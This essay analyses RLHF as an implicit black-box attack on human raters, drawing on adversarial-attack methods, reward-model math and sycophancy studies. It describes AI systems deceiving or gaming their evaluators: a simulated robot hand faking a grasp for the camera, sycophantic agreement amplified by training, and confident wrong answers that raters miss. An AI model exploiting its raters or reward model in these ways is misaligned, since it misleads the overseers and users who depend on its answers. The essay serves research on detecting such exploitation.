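# Training against human approval as a black-box attack on raters

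## What training on human approval is, and what a black-box attack is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. In machine learning security, a black-box attack is a search for inputs that make a system err. The attacker sees the system's outputs but not its internal workings.

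One argument in AI safety is that RLHF works like a black-box attack on the people who supply the feedback. Training submits many answers to human judgment and reinforces the ones people approve of. It can therefore find answers that people approve of for bad reasons, even though nobody set out to find them. Whether a particular run has done this is an empirical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of both RLHF and black-box attacks.

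### From a rater's choice to a changed model

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions, which developers make by training a text-continuing model on examples of questions with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates how much such further training changes a model's responses by comparing two models given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a text-continuing model, names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained assistant, answers in two sentences.

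The reference policy is the model just before it is trained on human judgments. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model that training changes, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The model draws each answer at random from that distribution, so it may give different answers if asked the same question twice. This is how training comes across answers that no one planned.

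Next the developer draws two answers to the same prompt and shows them to a rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user leaving feedback. The rater picks the better one. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title), Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers collect choices because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch.

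The resulting dataset records which answer a rater chose but not why. The label is the same whether the rater preferred an answer because it was right or because it was longer and sounded more confident. *Alignment Tampering* examines how this gap can lead RLHF to amplify a model's biases. If a model's better answers also happen to carry a bias, raters choose them for their quality, and a reward learned from those choices can favor the bias too. In the paper's experiments, RLHF amplified biases ranging from favorite keywords to brand promotion and sexist propaganda.

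Human choices are too slow and expensive to steer training step by step, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers with choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point above B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the rater picks A. A gap of two points gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

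To fit the network, the developer computes a loss for each comparison in the dataset. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the network scores that choice one point above the alternative and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Lambert regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. Liu and colleagues point out that its standard version assumes that all raters judge quality on the same scale, which real raters do not.

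From here on, the reward model stands in for the raters. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to get a higher score without changing the weights. The model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

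An unchecked optimizer would raise the score by any route open to it, including faults in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The unit is the nat, and the value is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the reference policy hedges in half of its answers and sounds certain in the other half, and training changes nothing except the split, which becomes 10 to 90. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. It grows fastest when the policy comes to favor answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave. Nobody can sum over every possible answer,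 so in practice developers sample answers from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio.

The full objective is the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert and the statistical survey both derive its exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Optimization pressure can be measured by η = 1/τ. If one answer scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5.

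*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, applied the KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimization of the reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

Direct preference methods train the policy without a separate reward model. They adjust the policy until its probabilities, relative to those of the reference policy, predict the raters' choices through the same Bradley–Terry formula.

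RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. The argument about raters applies only to the parts of training where the reward comes from human approval, either given directly by raters or predicted by a reward model.

### Adversarial inputs and what an attacker can see

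An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a system gets it wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate it with an image classifier that correctly recognizes a tiger cat. After small, specific changes to the pixels, which a person often cannot see, the same classifier reports a bus. The attack is the algorithm that finds the changes, and attacks differ mainly in the access they need:

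- With gradients, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to each pixel does most to cause the error.
- With scores, the attacker sees how confident the model is in each label, nudges the input, watches the numbers move and estimates the gradient from that.
- With hard labels, the attacker sees only the final decision, "cat" or "bus".
- With a surrogate only, the attacker trains a substitute for the target, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of its internals, and hopes that the result also works on the original. It often does.

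Brendel and colleagues designed their Boundary Attack to show that hard labels are enough to attack a classifier. It begins with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, perhaps pure noise, and takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original picture. It keeps a step only if the classifier still gets the image wrong. On standard image collections, the attack ended with changes about as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks, without needing an account of why the classifier fails.

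Usage of "black box" varies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the term only for attacks where the attacker has just general knowledge of the target, and calls an attack "gray box" when the attacker can send queries. The argument about RLHF uses the broader sense, in which a black-box attacker can query the target as often as the budget allows but cannot inspect its internals.

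An attack also needs a criterion of success, which the attacker chooses. The Boundary Attack works with almost any criterion, including ones unrelated to misclassification. For an attack on raters, the natural criterion is that an answer wins approval without deserving it, so someone has to define "deserving".

### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in its experiment on question answering and programming. Most confusion about this subject comes from treating them as the same thing. Verified correctness is whether an answer passes a check that does not depend on the rater, such as comparison with a known answer or a full suite of tests. Approval is a favorable judgment by a rater, usually one person with limited time. The training reward is the number that training optimizes,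 which in most runs is the reward model's score.

Suppose a model writes a program that works on small inputs and crashes on large ones. The program fails the full test suite. A rater with ten minutes tries two small inputs, sees the right output and approves. A reward model trained on such raters' judgments also gives the program a high score. The rater's approval and the reward model's score therefore both disagree with the test result.

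Training optimizes only the reward, which approximates human approval, which in turn approximates correctness. Either approximation can fail. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Any rater who saw such output would reject it, so this is a failure of the reward model, not of the raters' judgment. He also mentions models that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than before. If raters approve of those answers too, the policy has learned an exploit, meaning a feature that raises approval without raising verified correctness.

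Wen and colleagues emphasize the difference between fooling only the reward model and fooling people too. Fooling only the reward model does less harm, because people who recognize a bad answer can refuse it. It is also easier, because the optimizer receives the reward model's score directly, while a trick that works on people has to transfer from the reward model to them. Wen and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes. If people fall for rhetoric, a reward model trained on their judgments may have the same weakness, and a policy that exploits it in the reward model may also mislead people.

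For some tasks, no one can distinguish approval from correctness. Lambert, for example, asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. That question has no answer key, so no one can show that raters approved the wrong poem. An audit for exploits must therefore be limited to tasks where someone can establish the right answer independently.

### The claim, term by term

The FAR.AI essay contains an early version of the claim. It argues that when training optimizes an overseer's feedback, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective. The "adversary" need not be clever and may be plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The essay rates the risk of exploitation in RLHF as high, based on a high incentive and a medium ability to exploit, and labels these ratings subjective. It focuses mainly on exploitation of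 the reward model, but allows that a system may also learn to trick the human.

The strongest defensible form of the claim is conditional. Suppose that raters sometimes approve wrong answers, and that some feature of an answer makes this more likely. Suppose also that the reference policy sometimes produces this feature, and that the reward model has learned the raters' preference for it. Then training for reward will tend to make the feature more common, as far as the KL penalty allows, and approval will rise more than correctness does. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this.

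Any of these suppositions can fail in a given run. Even if they all hold, RLHF need not make models less accurate overall, since much of what raters like may be correct. Lambert, however, describes over-optimization as "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. This claim concerns the step from approval to reward and leaves open whether people accept the resulting answers.

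| | Attack on an image classifier | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The classifier | The raters |
| Query | An image goes in, a label comes out | A pair of answers goes in, a choice comes out |
| Surrogate | A substitute that the attacker trains | The reward model |
| Query budget | How many labels the attacker may draw | How many judgments the run may draw |
| Limit on change | The size of the change to the pixels | The KL divergence from the reference policy |
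| Success | The classifier mislabels the altered image | Approval rises more than verified correctness |

The analogy fits some rows better than others. A pixel limit constrains one image, while the KL penalty constrains a whole distribution over answers, and nobody can compute a gradient through a human rater.

For the last row, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal model. An attack on a reward model succeeds if it produces two answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores the first higher, while a "gold" reward, a stand-in for what people value, scores the second higher. In tests with a simulated gold reward, pairs of similar answers sometimes met this condition by chance, so the paper used a stricter rule for those tests. It required the first answer to score above average with the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the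 gold reward.

The same idea applies to raters, with approval replacing the reward model's score and verified correctness replacing the gold reward. One wrong answer that a rater preferred is weak evidence that training exploited the rater, because raters made mistakes before the training too. An auditor needs to see approval rise relative to correctness between the reference policy and the trained one.

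### An example run

Consider an invented training run with round numbers. Fifty raters make 100,000 comparisons, 2,000 each on average. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, and that model scores 2 million answers during reinforcement learning. Training ends with the policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy. An auditor has 1,000 test questions with known answers.

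A comparison involves two answers, so the raters read at most 200,000 of them, a tenth of the number that the reward model scored. It is quite possible that no person ever saw any of the 2 million. The 10 nats mean that an answer from the trained policy is, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. That is a large shift, but the figure would be the same whether the policy had moved toward correct answers or toward persuasive wrong ones. The auditor will have to ask:

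1. Did the reference policy already produce answers that win approval without being correct, and how strongly did training favor them?
2. What could a bare choice between two answers reveal about the raters' weaknesses?
3. Which of the features that raised the reward model's score also win over people?
4. Does the query budget consist of the 100,000 human choices, or do the 2 million scores count toward it as well?
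5. Did the raters finish before the optimization began, or did they go on to judge answers from the changed policy?
6. Would an exploit have to work on most of the fifty raters, or would a few be enough?
7. How much room did 10 nats leave for a harmful change?
8. On the 1,000 questions, how much did approval rise, and how much did correctness?

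## How selection finds exploits that nobody is looking for

### The robot hand

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which one came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) notes that the raters saw the scene from only one angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the incident as a policy tricking its evaluators.

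*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. The policy begins by moving at random. Raters compare clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and spend about three to five seconds on each pair. A reward predictor, the forerunner of today's reward models, learns from their choices, and the policy learns to raise the predicted reward. Raters keep judging new clips as the policy changes.

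OpenAI's post doesn't describe how the grasping run unfolded, but the method suggests how the trick could arise. A hand that moves at random will sometimes pass in front of the object. A rater who compares that clip with one where the hand is far away picks the one that looks more like a grasp. The predictor then assigns more reward to that position, the policy moves there more often, and raters see more clips of it. Random motion hardly ever produces the precise series of movements a real grasp takes, so the policy is much more likely to come across the illusion.

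No step in this loop requires the policy to represent the camera or the rater. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, notes that the robot's deception emerged although the system had no explicit awareness of a human evaluator. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses a functional definition of deception, based on how the receiver of a signal responds and whether the response benefits the signaler, which requires neither intention nor belief. Some readers will want to keep the word for cases with intent.

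The hovering hand fooled the raters, and was probably not just a fault in the predictor. Raters kept judging new clips during training, so they had chances to reject it. The remedy also points to the raters, because the researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge and left the learning algorithm unchanged. Once raters can see that the hand is hovering, the same procedure selects against it.

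### Why a trait spreads

The robot started from random motion, and its training had no reference policy to stay close to. A language model starts from a competent one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a result for that case. They begin with the exact optimum of KL-regularized training (they write β for η):

π_η(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(ηr(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(ηr) over the reference policy's answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

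Now pick any trait of an answer, such as a false citation or agreement with the user. Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the trait's frequency. After training, that frequency is E[g · e^(ηr)] / Z, where E stands for an average under the reference policy. Subtracting the old frequency, E[g], and using the fact that Z is E[e^(ηr)], gives

change in frequency = (E[g · e^(ηr)] − E[g] · E[e^(ηr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z

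When answers with the trait carry more weight, on average, than answers without it, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common. If the covariance is negative, the trait becomes rarer. The formula has no term for anyone's purpose or for why the reward is higher, so a trait that earns reward by fooling the rater spreads in the same way as one that earns it by helping the user.

Suppose a trait appears in 10 percent of the reference policy's answers and adds one unit of reward, all else equal. At η = 1, the weight on those answers is e, or about 2.72, and the weight on the others is 1. The new frequency is 0.1 · 2.72 / (0.1 · 2.72 + 0.9), or 23 percent. At η = 3, the weight is about 20 and the frequency reaches 69 percent. The trait's odds start at 1 to 9, and each unit increase in η multiplies them by e.

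The Price equation, a decades-old result in evolutionary theory, describes how selection changes the average of a trait. As *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) states it, selection raises the average of any quantity that correlates positively with fitness in the current population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a toy model of post-training with a finite list of prompts and actions, where the change in a trait at each step equals its covariance with the selection weight. One group of simulations holds the rewards fixed and varies only which actions carry the trait. The trait's course differs between these runs but the reward curve is the same, so a developer who watched only reward could not tell the runs apart.

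Because e^(ηr) grows so steeply, average reward can be a misleading guide to whether a trait spreads. When η is small, the trait spreads if its answers earn more reward on average. When η is large, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed case, and the table below gives a numerical example. In both columns, the trait starts at 10 percent and every answer with it scores 1. The other answers all score 0 in the left column, but in the right column one in a hundred of them scores 5.

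| η | All other answers score 0 | 1% of other answers score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 11% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 69% | under 0.01% |

In the right column, light training spreads the trait and heavier training nearly eliminates it. The reverse can also happen, which is more worrying for an auditor. If most misleading answers score badly but a few are extremely persuasive, an auditor looking at the average reward would expect training to suppress misleading answers, but strong training will spread the persuasive ones.

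Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of n answers changes a trait's frequency by n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change depends on how the reward model ranks answers, not on the size of the reward gaps between them. If a trait appears in 10 percent of answers and the reward model always ranks those answers above the others, the chosen answer has the trait whenever any of the n candidates has it. That happens 34 percent of the time with four candidates and 81 percent with sixteen. This formula is exact, whereas the one for training describes an optimum that algorithms such as PPO only approach.

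### From a rater's bias to a sycophantic model

The covariance formula takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues also work out how a reward comes to favor one bad trait, sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A sycophantic answer agrees, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

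A mixed pair contains one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Only mixed pairs show whether raters prefer agreement to correction, because a comparison between two agreeing answers can only show which of those two is better. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. B is zero if raters are indifferent in every pair and positive if the average log-odds favor agreement.

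Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that raters choose the first over the second. So if the formula fits the raters and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward is exactly B higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When B is positive, the covariance between agreement and reward is also positive, so the policy becomes more sycophantic, at least under light training.

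A policy's behavior can change a good deal even if no rater is more than slightly partial to agreement. If raters pick the agreeing answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs, whichever two answers they see, the log-odds are 0.41, and each unit of η multiplies the policy's odds of agreement by 1.5. A policy that agreed with the misconception 10 percent of the time will do so 14 percent of the time at η = 1 and 27 percent at η = 3.

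A reward model can penalize agreement on average even though raters usually choose it, so a majority preference is not quite the right test of whether training will increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues show this with a construction like the following. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 70 percent of their mixed pairs, while the tenth is so poor that it wins once in 10,000. Raters prefer agreement 63 percent of the time overall, but B is about −0.16 because the rare, severe losses dominate the average. Even so, training at η = 1 would raise agreement from 10 percent to 19 percent in this example, since it eliminates the terrible agreeing answers and boosts the others. An auditor would do better to look at the whole spread of rewards than at B alone.

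Real choices also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer example in which this misfit reverses the conclusion, making the reward gap negative even though B is positive. They prove that the conclusion holds when B is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters lean toward agreement. An answer that supports the user may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception, so the agreeing answer looks correct. The researchers conjecture that this second reason makes the bias worse when people label answers to their own prompts. They also cite earlier work that found a preference for belief-matching answers after controlling for truthfulness. Like the people who watched the robot hand, raters who share the misconception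 choose the answer that looks right to them.

### How often reward models favor agreement

To see how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers from standard collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions that put pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the user. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

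On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's reply. The reward favored correction on most prompts, so these figures fall well short of showing that preference training makes models sycophantic across the board. But a reward that favors agreement on a third of users' misconceptions gives an optimizer many opportunities to raise the score by agreeing.

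The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n to a different model, which had not yet gone through RLHF. As n grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts tilted toward agreement and less sycophantic on prompts tilted toward correction. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original. This result and OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 both fit the theory, but neither isolates the tilt as the cause.

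These tests support the step from reward to behavior better than the step from raters to reward. No person judged the 128 answers, so nobody measured B. The reward models had learned from human choices, but their tendency to score agreement higher could come partly from how they generalize. The researchers also instructed the model to support the user's stance in one condition and to put accuracy first in the other, rather than waiting for it to agree or disagree unprompted. Such instructions can change tone as well as content, so the supportive answers may have been warmer and less hedged, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that reason. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

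The best-of-n result partly addresses this worry, because its candidates came from a model without those instructions and the direction of the tilt still matched. But the same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the winners. The experiment therefore shows that a tilt measured on instructed answers carries over to ordinary ones, but it does not show whether people would have picked the same winners.

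### What selection can reach and what it removes

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance formula makes the change in its frequency proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's frequency under the reference policy. If p is zero, the change is zero, however much raters would have liked the trait, so selection can amplify only what the policy already produces. Similarly, in the evolutionary theory paper, a population without mutation can rise only to the highest fitness present at the start.

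Shapira and colleagues infer that the effect nearly disappears on questions where the reference policy is confident and ignores the user's stance. This inference is right for small reward gaps but unreliable for large ones. For example, a trait might appear in one answer in 10,000 and raters might prefer it 96 percent of the time, a reward gap of about 3.2. At η = 3, the optimum would have the trait in about 58 percent of answers. In the example run, an auditor who drew one reference answer to each of the 1,000 test questions would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the trait. But even at its original frequency, it would appear about 200 times in the 2 million answers scored during optimization.

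The formula reweights every possible answer, including ones so improbable that 2 million samples would never contain them, but actual training can directly reinforce only the answers it samples. Each update to a neural network also changes the probabilities of similar answers, so a long run can still move in small steps toward behavior that was practically absent at the start. The robot presumably progressed this way from random motion to a steadily placed hand. Auditors can most easily trace traits that were visible in the reference policy, and they need to search later versions of the policy for the rest.

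The same mathematics helps the developer when raters notice a fault. If a flaw appears in 10 percent of answers and lowers the reward by one unit, training reduces it to 4 percent at η = 1 and to about half a percent at η = 3. DeepMind (2017) stressed in its post on the robot experiments that a person can spot and correct undesired behavior while reviewing only about 0.1 percent of what the agent does. This is a strength of the method and a large part of why developers use it, but it depends on the person recognizing the behavior as undesired.

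The errors that remain after such training are disproportionately ones that raters miss. Suppose that on the auditor's 1,000 questions the reference policy gives 800 correct answers, 100 errors that raters notice and 100 that they miss. A noticed error lowers the reward by one unit. The outcome at η = 1 depends on how the missed errors score. In the middle column below, they receive the same reward as correct answers. In the right-hand column, they receive one unit more, perhaps because they sound more certain.

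| Answers to 1,000 questions | Before training | After, if unnoticed errors score the same as correct answers | After, if unnoticed errors score one unit more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 854 | 722 |
| Errors that raters notice | 100 | 39 | 33 |
| Errors that raters miss | 100 | 107 | 245 |

In the middle column, the policy has improved, but raters now miss nearly three quarters of its errors, up from half. In the right-hand column, the policy has become less accurate. If raters approve every answer in which they notice no error, approval rises from 900 to 961 in the middle column and to 967 in the right-hand column.

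## What each comparison by a rater reveals to the optimizer

In security terms, a rater's choice between two answers is a hard-label query, because it shows which answer won but not by how much. An optimizer can still use repeated comparisons like this to improve almost anything adjustable.

### Attacks that see only the decision

In Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, each step toward the original image has two parts. The attack first makes a small random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then queries the classifier for a label. If the label is now correct, the attack discards the move. If the label is still wrong, the attack tries a small move straight toward the original and queries the classifier again.

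The attack also uses the same replies to set its step size. Close up, the boundary between images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong looks flat, so about half of all small sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps, and otherwise it lengthens them. The moves toward the original image have to shrink as the attack gets closer to it, and the attack ends when they are close to zero.

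This walk uses each reply only to accept or reject a step. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the replies into a number. Their attacker picks a direction θ, travels along it from the original image until the label changes, and calls the distance g(θ). Once the attacker has an interval that contains the change, each query halves it, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its width. The label jumps from right to wrong, but g usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can estimate its slope. That takes a random vector u, a small step size β and a second measurement:

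slope estimate = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

The attacker averages this over twenty random vectors and turns θ toward a nearer part of the boundary. The method doesn't need a gradient from the target, and neither a human rater nor a classifier made of decision trees has one. It also worked on a decision-tree classifier, where it found imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries.

HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) estimates a direction with fewer queries. The attacker starts at a point on the boundary, adds many small random vectors to it one at a time, and gives each vector a plus sign if the resulting label is wrong and a minus sign if it is right. Averaging the signed vectors mostly cancels the parts that run along the boundary, leaving a direction that points across it. The attacker jumps in that direction, then moves back toward the original until it reaches the boundary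 at a closer point.

| Attack | What the attacker got | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | The smallest change it could find | About 1.2 million |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | An average change of 3.1, against 3.8 for the Boundary Attack after 260,797 queries | 237,342 |
| HopSkipJump, 2020 | A small change | Over 10,000 |
| Targeted Edge-informed Attack, 2025 | A 60 percent cut in the distance to another image, with the label unchanged | 251 |

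These rows measure different achievements, so the fall from 1.2 million queries to 251 exaggerates the progress. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer than 1.2 million queries if the change only has to be imperceptible. The HopSkipJump figure comes from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a rival method.

The 2025 result is from Swaminathan and Akgün's *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*. Their attack starts with, say, a photograph of a bee-eater and blends in a photograph of a spoonbill, mostly leaving the bee-eater's edges alone because they help keep the classifier's label the same. The next-best attack needed 845 queries to make the same 60 percent cut in the distance to the spoonbill photograph. The remaining 40 percent is easy to see, and closing most of it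 took thousands more queries and a second attack.

Some attacks need fewer queries because they assume something about where the weakness lies. Shukla and colleagues searched only coarse patterns that 972 numbers can describe, rather than all 150,528 numbers in the image, so their attack could work with fewer than 1,000 queries. Something similar may hold for raters. A language model has already learned broad patterns, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user, and finding out how raters respond to one of them may take few comparisons, whereas testing every possible wording separately would take an enormous number.

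### From single choices to a direction of improvement

HopSkipJump's averaging also works without a boundary. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) considers a person who can compare versions of something but can't score their quality. The algorithm adds two random variations to the current version, asks the person which result is better, and records the difference between the variations, pointing from the loser to the winner. Tang and colleagues prove that if quality varies smoothly, the average of these differences points toward improvement, with an error that shrinks as the variations get smaller.

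Suppose an answer has two adjustable features, confidence and length, and raters respond only to confidence. The more confident answer then wins each pair, so every recorded difference between winner and loser points toward more confidence. The winner is longer about as often as it is shorter, so the differences in length average out. After a few dozen pairs, the average difference points clearly toward confidence, although no rater has mentioned it and the algorithm contains no definition of it.

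A rater who ranks six items settles fifteen pairs at once, though these overlap and reveal less than fifteen separate comparisons would. In tests on mathematical functions, a full ranking of ten variations led to better results than the single best of a hundred. A ranking of ten items picks out one of 3.6 million possible orders, while naming the best of a hundred picks out one of only a hundred possibilities. With full rankings, the optimizer did about as well as one that saw the functions' actual values.

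Tang and colleagues also tried the method with human judges and Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. The model starts each image from random numbers, 576 in this experiment. The researchers left the model unchanged and searched for better starting numbers. In one kind of round, a person saw six variations and ranked the best ones. In the other kind, the person picked one of several candidates at different distances along the estimated direction. After 10 to 20 rounds, one image had more realistic fingers and eyes, and another showed the orange juice that its prompt had asked for.

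These images required very little human feedback. A full ranking of six images has 720 possible outcomes, or about 9.5 bits, so even twenty rounds would supply only about 190 bits. The researchers ranked the images themselves and presented only a few examples, so we can't tell from the experiment whether other viewers would have liked the results. It does show that a few rounds of rankings alone can steer a search through hundreds of dimensions toward what one person likes.

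### When raters make mistakes

An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, but raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. This inconsistency hurts some search methods much more than others.

Repeated halving often fails when raters make mistakes, because a single wrong reply sends the search into the wrong half. If each reply is right 75 percent of the time, all ten replies are right only 6 percent of the time. An attacker could put each question to 19 independent raters and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99 percent of the time, but the search would then take 190 judgments instead of ten.

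Averaging tolerates rater mistakes better. If a rater is right 75 percent of the time on every pair, each wrong reply cancels a right one, which leaves half of the signal. Matching the precision of error-free replies then takes four times as many comparisons.

In practice, raters are less reliable when two answers are nearly alike. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend variations large enough for people to notice. But large variations say less about which small change would help, so the search has to compromise. The compromise appears in a proof by Wang, Wang and Johanssson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*. Their algorithm compares the current version with one random variation at a time, and each of the two evaluations has its own random error. They measure how far the search is from a point where no small change helps, and bound that distance after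 T steps by a quantity of the order of

1/√T + noise

More comparisons shrink the first term but not the second. Together the terms give only an upper limit on the error, so they don't prove that noisy comparisons must stop a search from improving. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the better of two answers wins more than half the time, however close they are, so averaging enough comparisons should still reveal the direction of improvement. The paper's test had only one adjustable parameter, far fewer than a language model has.

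In the same month, Ye (2025) reached a more favorable result in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*. Ye's algorithm receives only rankings, yet the number of queries it needs grows at the same rate as for methods that see noisy values. The proof assumes that the same random disturbance affects every item in a ranking. That assumption fits a rater with unusual but consistent taste, while Wang and colleagues' model better fits a rater who skims one answer and reads the other carefully. Real raters presumably show both patterns, so neither result settles how efficiently an optimizer can learn from them.

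### How many bits a choice carries

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let the question be which of two answers most raters would prefer. If the optimizer has no idea beforehand, and a rater picks the generally preferred answer with probability p, one choice reveals

1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.75, each comparison reveals at most 0.19 bits, because the optimizer still has a one-in-four chance of being wrong about the pair, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. In the example run, 100,000 comparisons by such raters therefore yield at most about 19,000 bits.

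| How often the rater picks the generally preferred answer | Bits per comparison | Bits from 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 2,900 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 18,900 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 53,100 |
| 100% | 1 | 100,000 |

The true figure could be lower, because many choices are predictable. If the optimizer already predicts with 90 percent confidence which answer most raters prefer, a choice by the same 75-percent rater reveals only 0.07 bits. The figure could also be higher, since the calculation assumes that raters are equally reliable on every pair. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, raters still pick the preferred answer 75 percent of the time overall, but the average choice reveals 0.5 bits, provided the optimizer can distinguish the two kinds of pair. A two-way choice can never reveal more than one bit. The 2 million scores add nothing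 to the total, because the reward model learned about these particular raters only from their choices.

Nineteen thousand bits is about 2.4 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. That is tiny compared with a model that has billions of weights. The Boundary Attack, at one bit per query, could get about sixty times as much information to alter a single image. But 20 bits are enough to single out one pattern from a million. The reference policy can already sound authoritative, so the raters' choices only have to indicate that authoritative answers win.

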